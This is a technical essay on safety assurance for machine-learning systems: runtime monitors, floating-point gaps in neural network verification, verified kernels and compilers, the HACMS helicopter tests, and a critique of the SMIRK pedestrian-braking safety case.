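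The tests used a few props and don't provide a failure rate, but they show that a very small program can catch a perception error. The program's guarantee is also quite narrow. If it allows gaps of 10 centimetres, a certificate can be valid even when a signpost 8 centimetres wide stands in the lane. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same hole, so the car stops for both. The car also stops on an empty road if a bug produces a bad certificate. The checker still relies on the laser scanner and the brakes.

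### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general argument for such designs in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They think it is currently infeasible to understand a learned component well enough to trust it with a critical task. But the harm often depends on a few quantities that ordinary instruments can measure. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. Conventional navigation can locate the aircraft, and conventional guidance can turn it back at the boundary. The verified part stays the same size however large the learned pilot is.

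This works because the safety requirement is simple. The boundary doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft inside the airspace, and preventing them would require a different guard with different sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers sometimes change the task to make a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

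They see an unsolved dilemma for cars in ordinary traffic. A guard without machine learning can be verified, but it can do little more than brake hard for whatever is in front. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A guard with learned perception could react earlier and more gently, but nobody can currently verify it.

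They propose to combine the two, as nuclear power stations do. There, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it approaches the edge of its normal range, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, a second learned system could take the middle position. Suppose the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The second system could change lanes as a precaution, so that the emergency brake doesn't have to act. The safety case only needs to prove that this middle layer makes emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable.

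The middle layer helps less if it shares its perception with the main system, because both then miss the same pedestrians. Separate perception systems should do better, but their failure rates can't be multiplied, because some scenes are hard for every system. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent, and Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible way to establish that.

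*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) extends the advice to AI systems in general and recommends treating learned components as untrusted black boxes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise relies on a simplex layer where full verification is infeasible. Some proposals for guaranteed safe AI also include runtime monitors.

### Sensors, fallbacks and false alarms

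A monitor can act only on what its sensors report. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a laser-based obstacle detector that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. If, for illustration, k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers an obstacle half a metre high up to 40 metres away, which is just enough for the car in the dry braking example. It covers an obstacle 30 centimetres high only up to 20 metres away, so the car would have to slow to about 14 metres per second (51 km/h). The proof also assumes working sensors, working brakes and obstacles that don't move towards the car.

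The fallback has to be safe as well. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Sometimes no safe fallback exists, as in the ACAS Xu collision where the aircraft was too slow to escape.

Monitors can also raise false alarms. A monitor that runs every 50 milliseconds, as on the delivery robot, makes 72,000 decisions an hour. If one in a million is a false alarm, the system makes an unnecessary emergency intervention about every 14 hours. People who have to put up with these interventions will want to loosen the monitor, and designers feel the same pressure before anyone uses the system. Jäger and colleagues, for example, estimated bends from a longer stretch of path on the real robot than in their idealised simulation, to prevent noise from causing false alarms. They note that this can underestimate sharp bends and miss real dangers.

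Bansal and colleagues use a proof to justify a less restrictive monitor. The older design brakes for any nearby obstacle that the main system has missed, even one in the next lane. The new design uses the main system's lane detection to brake only for obstacles in the car's lane. They prove that the car remains safe with the new design if only obstacle detection fails. If lane detection fails too, neither design guarantees safety, but the new one can be much worse.

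They describe the added risk as marginal, but their formula also allows a large increase. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error directly causes unsafe behaviour, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle causes unsafe behaviour when nothing stops it, and f₃ the chance that the lane error disables the monitor. When both faults are present, the risk is f₁ in the older design and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) in the new one. If f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the risk rises from 10% to about 50%.

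The risk then depends on how often the two faults occur together. Bansal and colleagues call the two functions independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their test system, a single network produces both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so one bad input could easily corrupt both.

### Detected and silent departures

A monitor divides the uncovered remainder into events that it detects and events that pass without any signal.

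| Departure from the proof | With a monitor |
|---|---|
| The main controller proposes an unsafe action | detected before the action, if the model is right |
| The system responds differently from the model | detected at the next measurement, if the monitor checks the model |
| An obstacle is too low or too thin for the sensor | silent |
| A sensor gives a wrong but plausible reading | silent |
| The specification leaves out a harm | silent |

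Detectors for unfamiliar camera images can flag some perception failures that would otherwise be silent, but they miss any failure on an image that looks ordinary.

Whether the monitor detects an excursion affects the bound q · h from the opening section, where q is the chance per hour of leaving the conditions of the proof and h is the chance of harm when that happens. If q is again 10⁻³, and a monitor detects 99% of these excursions and its fallback reduces their h to 10⁻⁶, the detected excursions contribute about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The undetected 1% still have an h of 0.01 and contribute 10⁻⁷, a hundred times as much, so a better fallback would hardly change the total.

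The safety case therefore needs evidence for the 99%, and the monitor's log can't supply it because it lists only the excursions the monitor detected. Counting the ones it missed requires comparing the log with an independent record, such as data from better sensors on a test vehicle, a list of deliberately injected faults, or reports of accidents and near misses.

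## Verified code and the machine it runs on

A runtime monitor, the neural network it supervises and the backup controller are all programs. A proof about any of them usually concerns an idealised computation, which can differ from what the processor does. Some researchers call this difference the implementation gap.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers treat a neural network as a function on real numbers. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits. Single precision, a common format, keeps 24 binary digits. Consider the sum

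2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1. In single precision, working from left to right, the addition should give 16,777,217, but that needs 25 binary digits and single precision keeps only 24. The computer rounds the sum back to 16,777,216, and the subtraction then leaves 0. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first.

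A neuron in a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits the work among many units running in parallel. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and the number of images the network handles at once, and it can change from one run to the next. Because the processor rounds the results as it adds, a different order can change the output. The differences are usually tiny, but a robustness proof only has to show that the right label's lead over the others stays above zero. If the smallest lead among the inputs the proof covers is 0.0000001, rounding can reverse it.

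Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases. They trained robust networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify that the network would give the same label to every image within a fixed distance of it. They then used MIPVerify to find the image within that distance that came closest to getting a different label, and made tiny random changes to it until the running network mislabelled it. The mislabelled image was still within the certified distance.

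Each random change was at most about a twenty-thousandth of one brightness level. Even a thousand of them in the same direction would add up to only a twentieth of a level, which an ordinary 8-bit image file can't record. An attacker would therefore have to feed numbers directly into the network. A camera image could cause the same failure only by chance, and probably rarely would. For example, if the smallest leads of certified images were spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the numerical error were 10⁻⁵, rounding could matter for one certified image in a million.

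### Verifiers that are sound only for the ideal network

A more careful verifier allows for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact answer always lies between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this doesn't make the verifier sound for the deployed network, whose output may differ from the exact answer. In the example above, a verifier that does the subtraction first gets exactly 1, with nothing to round, and concludes that the output is always 1, but a machine that works from left to right outputs 0.

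The bounds hold for the deployed program if it always adds in one known order and the verifier follows that order with the same arithmetic. If the machine may use any order, a verifier that follows only one can miss possible outputs. Always adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not solve this. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general.

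To test existing verifiers, researchers built versions of a digit-recognition network that work normally in some computing environments and fail in others. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, labelled 98.11% correctly when it received images in batches of ten but 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

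The researchers tested eight well-known verifiers, including a forerunner of the 2026 competition winner called β-CROWN, in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the fault when it appeared at a numerical precision other than the verifier's own. In three networks, the fault depended on the order of addition. All ten configurations detected it in the easiest network, four detected it in the next, and none detected it in the hardest. The hardest network's fault did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but some orders of addition do trigger it, so a verifier that covers every order should have detected it.

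Somebody has to build such a network on purpose, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to cause a collapse from 98% to 0.11%. The result matters most to a company that relies on a verification report when it accepts a network from a supplier. A simple accuracy test on the final machine would quickly reveal a fault that was active there, but the company would have to repeat the test after every change of chip, library or batch size.

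### Verifying the arithmetic that runs

The most direct remedy is to verify the deployed arithmetic, with its actual precision, rounding and order of operations. This requires a machine that always adds in the same order, and the proof then also assumes a particular chip, library and batch size. A change to any of them can invalidate the guarantee. Jia and Rinard note that some verification tools already allow for rounding in simple sums. They think the approach could extend to faster but less numerically accurate methods of computing image networks, though they had not seen this tested.

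Fixed-point networks avoid the ordering problem by storing numbers as integers with a fixed scale. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the available range. With 32-bit integers, the example gives 1 whichever operation comes first. However, converting a trained network to fixed-point arithmetic changes the function it computes, so the proof has to be about the converted network. The conversion may also make the network less accurate.

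A developer who wants to keep floating-point arithmetic can demand a safety margin. The verifier then has to prove that the right label leads by more than some amount δ, where δ exceeds the largest possible numerical error. For a sum of n numbers, a standard bound on the error, valid for any order of addition, is approximately

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For a thousand numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.006. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ the bound is about 4, which is larger than the exact answer, so a verifier that required this margin would refuse to certify that the output is positive.

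Errors in one layer feed into the next, so the provable bound grows with depth and may be too large to be useful for a deep network. Choosing δ by trial and error is easier, but Jia and Rinard warn that tuning parameters can't restore a guarantee against an attacker.

### The premises of seL4 and CompCert

Researchers have studied the implementation gap for longer in conventional software. The seL4 kernel is the core of an operating system and keeps the programs that run on it separate from each other. Its main theorem is that its C code does only what its formal specification allows. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team took two person-years to design and write the kernel, which has about 10,000 lines of C. The proof took another 11 person-years and is about 480,000 lines long.

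The seL4 developers assume that the hardware works, that the start-up code is correct, and that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct and manage the processor's caches properly. They also assume that no device writes to memory without going through the processor. A misbehaving network card could overwrite the kernel this way, so the drivers for such devices need their own verification. A separate theorem states that secrets don't leak between programs, but it covers only the channels in the hardware model. The developers know this model is incomplete, since an attacker may be able to learn secrets from how long operations take.

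The original proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct. On some processors, that assumption is no longer needed because an automatic tool proves that the machine code matches the C.

CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) explains that the theorem applies only if the compiler finishes successfully and the source program never does anything that C leaves undefined. Under those conditions, the assembly code behaves as the source program should.

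CompCert's proof relies on formal descriptions of C and the processor, on some unverified code at the beginning and end of the translation, and on Coq, the software that checks the proof. Coq has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that such a bug has accidentally hidden an error in CompCert, because the error would also have had to escape code inspection and testing.

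### Where testers found faults

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

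All of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in parts the proof did not cover. Six were in its unverified front end, which reads the source program. One of these made the compiled code evaluate "−1 is less than or equal to x" as false, even though x could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of numbers inside instructions. As a result, CompCert put −44,432 into a 16-bit field whose minimum is −32,768. The assembler, a separate program, detected the error.

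The verified middle part of CompCert, which optimises the program, produced no wrong code in about six processor-years of testing. All the other compilers tested had bugs in that part.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for faults in three research systems. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof. They found 16 faults:

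| Where | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deletes its old backup before writing the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
| Specification | 2 | A server may carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proof checker crashes, the build tool reports success |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The fault in the build tool let any program pass verification, however wrong it was. For comparison, the researchers reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol faults. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

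In both studies, then, the remaining faults were in the premises of the proofs. They were easier to find than faults in an unverified program, which could be on any line, because the premises were written down and took up little code. The faults that Fonseca and colleagues found were mostly in a few hundred lines where verified code meets unverified code, and their tests for those parts alone detect 13 of the 16. Developers can also verify a premise once they know about it. CompCert's main developer extended the verified portion partly in response to the bug reports from Yang and colleagues.

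A list of a proof's premises will omit any that nobody thought of. In one of the three systems, a server ran out of stack memory and crashed when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The crash occurred in code generated from the verified program, and the proof didn't cover how much memory that code would need.

Fonseca and colleagues also describe testing a specification for gaps by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether it still passes verification. They changed seven lines to switch off one system's protection against duplicate requests, and the verifier still accepted the system. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates. The same test would suit a neural network. If a network still satisfies the specification after its weights are damaged, the specification is probably too weak.

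The nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert for reactor protection software, but its safety case doesn't rest on the compiler's proof alone. Engineers draw the control logic as a diagram, and a program turns the diagram into C. A checker that shares no source code with that program then compares the C with the diagram before CompCert compiles it. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how developers noticed that the compiled programs copied data inefficiently. The code responsible was in an unverified part of the compiler. The developers replaced it with a verified version that allows faster copying, so the safety case no longer has to assume that this code is correct.

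Researchers have begun to extend proofs to the processor. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor design follows a roughly 700-line description of its instructions. When a proof about software uses the same description, the two proofs can be combined, and nobody has to trust the description. The remaining assumptions include models of the memory system and the outside world.

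Neural network verification is less disciplined about this. Jia and Rinard observed in 2020 that researchers in the field rarely discussed floating-point errors, so a safety engineer might not know that a proof depended on the batch size.

### The HACMS helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software against professional attackers in its HACMS programme. A later UK programme on safe AI builds on HACMS. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that a "red team" of security testers attacked the original version in 2013 and gained enough access to crash it or send it anywhere they liked.

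Engineers then rebuilt the software of the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight. They ran it on seL4 and divided it into separate compartments. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own compartment, which they assumed attackers could take over. They rewrote the critical communication software in a language that rules out common memory errors. Most of the code on the helicopter remained unverified.

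For the next test, the red team had six weeks, all the source code and full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment. On a smaller test vehicle, a quadcopter, they disabled the camera application in mid-flight. But they could not get out of the compartment, disrupt the flight of either vehicle or break in remotely. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

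Six weeks without a break-in do not prove that a break-in is impossible. But the proof already covered the kernel, so the attack mainly tested the proof's premises and how the engineers had put the system together. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole vehicle is still informal. The programme also excluded physical access and hardware attacks. Radio jamming could still stop commands from reaching the vehicle.

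Runtime monitors in a simplex design need this kind of separation. A monitor can restrain a neural network only if the software running the network can't overwrite the monitor's memory, and a verified kernel can guarantee that. HACMS engineers used seL4 this way to protect a verified monitor that kept the helicopter inside a permitted area. But the kernel can't check whether the data passing between compartments are true. If a compromised camera sends false images, the software that receives them has to check them.

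For the quadcopter, Klein and colleagues also assumed strong cryptography. An attacker who could forge commands from the ground station would not need to break the kernel, which would deliver the forged commands exactly as its specification requires. Cryptographic proofs rest on the assumption, called a hardness assumption, that no one can solve certain mathematical problems in a practical amount of time.

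## Pedestrian emergency braking: how a published safety case argues about what was not verified

Klein and colleagues used theorems about a kernel to argue that a whole helicopter was secure, but they made that argument only informally. A safety case has to spell out such an argument, and few complete public examples exist for systems that use machine learning. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system, along with the system's code, data and test results.

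SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its safety case contains no formal proof. Borg and colleagues relied on tests because they considered formal methods less mature for a network this complex (about 7.5 million parameters). But a safety case based on tests, like one based on a proof, still has to account for situations the evidence doesn't cover.

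### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK uses a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the system goes through these steps:

1. A neural network called YOLOv5 searches the camera image for a pedestrian.
2. If it finds one, a novelty detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
3. Simple rules exclude impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
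4. If nothing has ruled the pedestrian out, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The novelty detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a small set of numbers (1,024 here) and rebuilds the picture from them. It rebuilds familiar pictures fairly accurately, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar object, and SMIRK responds by not braking.

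In SMIRK, an alarm cancels the emergency braking, whereas in a simplex design an alarm from a monitor on the car's physical state triggers a safe fallback. Borg and colleagues chose to cancel the braking because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but can do nothing about a car that suddenly brakes for no reason.

### The requirements and the test results

The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

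All the images come from the simulator, which has eight human figures and five basic shapes, such as cones and pyramids. Borg and colleagues scripted 4,928 scenarios with people and 100 with shapes. They used different figures for training, internal tests and final verification, and engineers who had not developed the network ran the final tests. The table compares the main requirements with the results on the final verification images.

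| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the pedestrian found, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with the pedestrian missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images, within 80 m | at most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

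SMIRK meets the limit on false detections only with the novelty detector, but with the detector it breaks the limit in the last row. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences. The paper's results table uses a limit of 3% instead, and by that limit Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement.

### The argument and the standards behind it

Borg and colleagues present the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which represents a safety case as a tree. Claims are "goals", items of evidence are "solutions", and "strategies" explain how smaller goals support a larger one. Notes at the side record assumptions and justifications.

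The tree follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine learning component is safe. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, the requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage ends in its own argument, and the stages together produce 34 documents or other items of evidence. SMIRK's top claim is that the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements within the ODD. An assumption stated next to this claim is that these requirements are the right ones.

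That assumption matters a lot because the 93% limit comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could reach that limit but did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents.

The older road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. But a car using SMIRK could hit someone even when every part works as designed, because the network fails to recognise them. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. Under this standard, developers first test the dangerous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter any that remain.

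SMIRK's case does not follow two other relevant standards. UL 4600 requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it requires developers to track indicators that show when a claim in the case has become false. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the ISO approach to AI components and also calls for an assurance argument.

### Do the tests cover the ODD?

To test the complete system, Borg and colleagues listed the possible values of six conditions, including the pedestrian's appearance, speed and direction, which give 2,430 combinations. They tested 25, chosen so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, and added 13 scenarios with basic shapes. They then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

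SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 original scenarios and never braked for a shape, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second when a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards it, and it hit her at 15.99. Both tests counted as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid the collision. No system could have prevented every collision at such short range, but a second of hard braking should reduce the speed by far more than 0.01 metres per second. Something other than pedestrian detection probably went wrong, and the pass criterion did not detect it.

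One requirement is that the images include people standing still, a situation the paper describes as difficult for some detectors, but the scripts that generated the images list only pedestrian speeds from 1 to 4 metres per second. Three of the system tests, however, included a stationary pedestrian, and SMIRK braked in all three.

The search for unknown scenarios is the weakest part of the coverage claim. Borg and colleagues defined only scenarios that the simulator could run, and they acknowledge that "nothing ever appears in our simulated scenarios unless we add it". This is a fairly small problem inside the simulator, because its catalogue contains every object the car can meet. In this respect, SMIRK's simulated world is more like the 8-bit adder, whose inputs can all be listed, than like real traffic, where no complete list of objects exists.

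Real roads have no such catalogue. Rushby mentions on his SRI page a set of scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half required 5,287. He had only heard of this example, but if it is typical, a few dozen well-chosen scenarios could look thorough and still miss half the accidents.

### Nothing detects fog or nightfall

The top claim holds only within the ODD, so the case needs some assurance that the car is in it. An early version of the novelty detector examined the whole camera image and gave promising results for nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not reliably reject basic shapes because a single object changes only a small part of the image. Borg and colleagues therefore restricted it to the area around a detected pedestrian.

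This solved the problem with shapes but removed the check on the surroundings. Suppose the car drives into fog and the radar reports an object ahead. If YOLOv5 doesn't find a pedestrian in the image, the process ends before the novelty detector receives the image, so the detector can't raise an alarm. It can only cancel a detection that YOLOv5 has already made.

A more direct approach is to measure the conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes an automated parking system whose ODD has numerical limits for visibility in fog, rainfall, light and speed. During driving, the system compares current readings with these limits and updates its confidence in the pedestrian detector. This requires suitable sensors and well-chosen limits, but it would detect the fog even when the camera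 image contains no recognisable pedestrian.

### The construction worker

The safety argument also includes the claim that SMIRK rejects objects unlike its training data. Its novelty detector does reject basic shapes, but it also rejects people. Within 50 metres, the detector raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927.

The final test images contain three figures, and the novelty detector added 13 misses for the businesswoman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the construction worker. The training images showed only two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the worker's clothes were probably unlike any in those images.

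All the added misses occurred within 50 metres. If about a third of the images in that range show the worker, SMIRK misses him in roughly 8% of them, which is above the 7% limit, although the average miss rate over all three figures is well below it. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the construction worker.

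These misses are more serious because SMIRK is designed to ignore an object for the rest of the encounter once the novelty detector has rejected it. A single wrong rejection before the car starts to brake can therefore prevent it from braking at all. Without this rule, a wrong rejection would delay braking by a tenth of a second, until the next image.

The novelty detector removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false detection removed. Because 97% of the test images show a pedestrian, the ratio would be different on a real road, where most objects are not pedestrians.

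The novelty detector does not check objects less than 10 metres away because its results at that range were too unreliable. This gap is small and matters mainly for objects that suddenly appear in front of the car. SMIRK makes its decision when a collision is four seconds away, and a car travelling at more than 9 km/h is then still over 10 metres from a stationary object.

### Is the driver a safe fallback?

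When SMIRK rejects an object, the safety case relies on the driver. An attentive driver usually has time to stop. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, and the driver needs about 53 metres to stop, assuming a 1.5-second reaction time and dry brakes that slow the car at 8 metres per second squared.

However, SMIRK has no driver interface, so the driver isn't told when the system withholds braking. Relying on the driver is least likely to work when the driver hasn't noticed the pedestrian, which is also when emergency braking is most valuable. The argument is still reasonable for a system that only assists a driver, because a car whose system doesn't brake is no worse than a car without the system, provided the driver hasn't come to depend on it. The same argument would not work for a driverless car.

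### How well novelty detectors work

Safety authorities such as EASA stress the need to monitor for unfamiliar inputs, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). The usual reasoning is that networks perform well on data like their training data and worse on anything else.

Unfamiliar images are only one source of errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that is in the training data, and a detector that looks only for novelty isn't designed to flag such a sign.

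Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured how much this matters for detecting people. They ran YOLOv8, a later relative of SMIRK's network, on a standard collection of everyday photographs, and it found 64.3% of the people. They then added novelty detectors that could reject a photograph as unsafe, each set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. With each of three standard novelty detectors, YOLOv8 found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the accepted photographs. Rejecting photographs at random would have given about 64.3%, so these detectors helped very little.

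They trained their own monitor to detect missed people rather than novelty, using photographs labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone. It compares YOLOv8's internal values with those of a general-purpose image network and treats disagreement as a sign of a miss. YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the photographs this monitor accepted.

This is a large improvement, but YOLOv8 still missed about 15% of the people in images that the monitor had accepted. The gains were smaller on unusual images. In bad weather, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and unusual images, which contradicts its results. Standard novelty detectors did better than the new monitor on sketches, where unfamiliarity is the main problem.

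These figures leave out the rejected images, and a car would need a safe response to each of them. Hodge and colleagues recommend giving a detector a measurable target, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given rate of correct detections. SMIRK is required only to reject false detections that do not "resemble the training data", with no numerical limit on how many pedestrians it may wrongly reject.

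### Assurance 2.0: looking for reasons to doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 to expose such weak steps. Their main rule is that each step should be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. An inductive step, in which the smaller claims only make the larger one likely, needs a stated reason and special attention. If a case divides a claim by hazard, for example, a side claim must establish that the list of hazards is complete.

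They distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for example because the tests were run on an older version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. SMIRK's failure to detect a construction worker is a rebutting defeater for the claim that it recognises pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

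Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of this, for evidence e and claim c, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

A value near 1 means strong support, a value near 0 means almost none, and a negative value means the evidence counts against the claim. The construction worker appeared in eight of SMIRK's system tests, including the randomly altered ones, and SMIRK braked every time. Suppose the claim is that SMIRK fails to brake for him in 1% of encounters, and the alternative is that it fails in 8%. If the tests are independent, the chance of eight successes is 0.92 under the claim and 0.51 under the alternative. The measure is then about 0.29, so the tests support the claim only weakly. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to exact numbers, but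 even a rough judgement would have prompted a comparison of how likely the test results are under the claim and under the alternative.

### Rewriting a step that relies on a proof

Suppose someone proved that SMIRK's network finds the pedestrian in every image of a set D, such as daylight views of the eight figures from 10 to 80 metres away. An inductive step might go straight from this proof to the claim that SMIRK is safe in use. A deductive version needs four smaller claims:

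| Claim | Evidence it needs | What SMIRK's case offers |
|---|---|---|
| The property holds in D | A proof from a sound verifier; checks that the deployed program and its arithmetic match the proof; tests that a detection leads to effective braking | Test results |
| Use stays in D, or the system detects a departure in time | Records of how often real images fall outside D; the detector's miss rate on independently labelled departures; the delay before an alarm | No records of real driving; a detector that cannot flag a missed pedestrian |
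| The fallback is safe | Trials of how often drivers stop in time after a warning; brake tests in the conditions where the fallback acts | A judgement that the driver can brake |
| What is left is tolerable | An estimate of the harm from undetected departures and failed fallbacks; a limit based on accident risk; a named person who accepts the remainder | Limits adapted from earlier work |

The step is deductive because the claims cover every possibility. An encounter either lies in D or doesn't. If it doesn't, the system either detects the departure in time or misses it. The last claim must therefore cover missed departures, the fallback's remaining failures, and any harm the specification leaves out.

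The second row would be difficult even with a good monitor. The case would need a method for deciding whether a camera image belongs to D, and it would also need to define "in time" with a number. For a driver who needs 53 metres to stop, a warning at 40 metres is too late. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the driver would need about 76 metres, almost as far as the car travels in four seconds.

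Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in the proof, 95% confident in each of the next two claims, and 98% confident in the last. If the claims are independent, multiplying these figures gives 88% confidence in the conclusion. If the claims may depend on each other, the assessor can add up the doubts (1% + 5% + 5% + 2% = 13%), which leaves at least 87% confidence. Making the proof virtually certain would raise this lower limit by only one percentage point, while better evidence about departures and the fallback could raise it by up to ten.

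A safety case also has to change when one of its claims fails in use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that updates a GSN argument whenever the results of a formal analysis change. It also proposes runtime monitors that reopen a claim when an assumption behind it proves false. The example is a robot that inspects nuclear stores. So far, only the design-time part has been implemented.

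Assurance 2.0 is not yet common. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies it to advanced AI models, cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence in a case.

### Paper safety

The most serious objection to safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, and so tend to find evidence that it is. British investigators reached a similar conclusion after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) describes the safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up for the aircraft. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, which Haddon-Cave called "an accident waiting to happen" in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity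 & Safety* (2013).

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the safety case had missed obvious risks and that the military's system had produced "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety". He criticised long documents, obscure language, audits that examined only the process, and the prior assumption that the aircraft was safe. His review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

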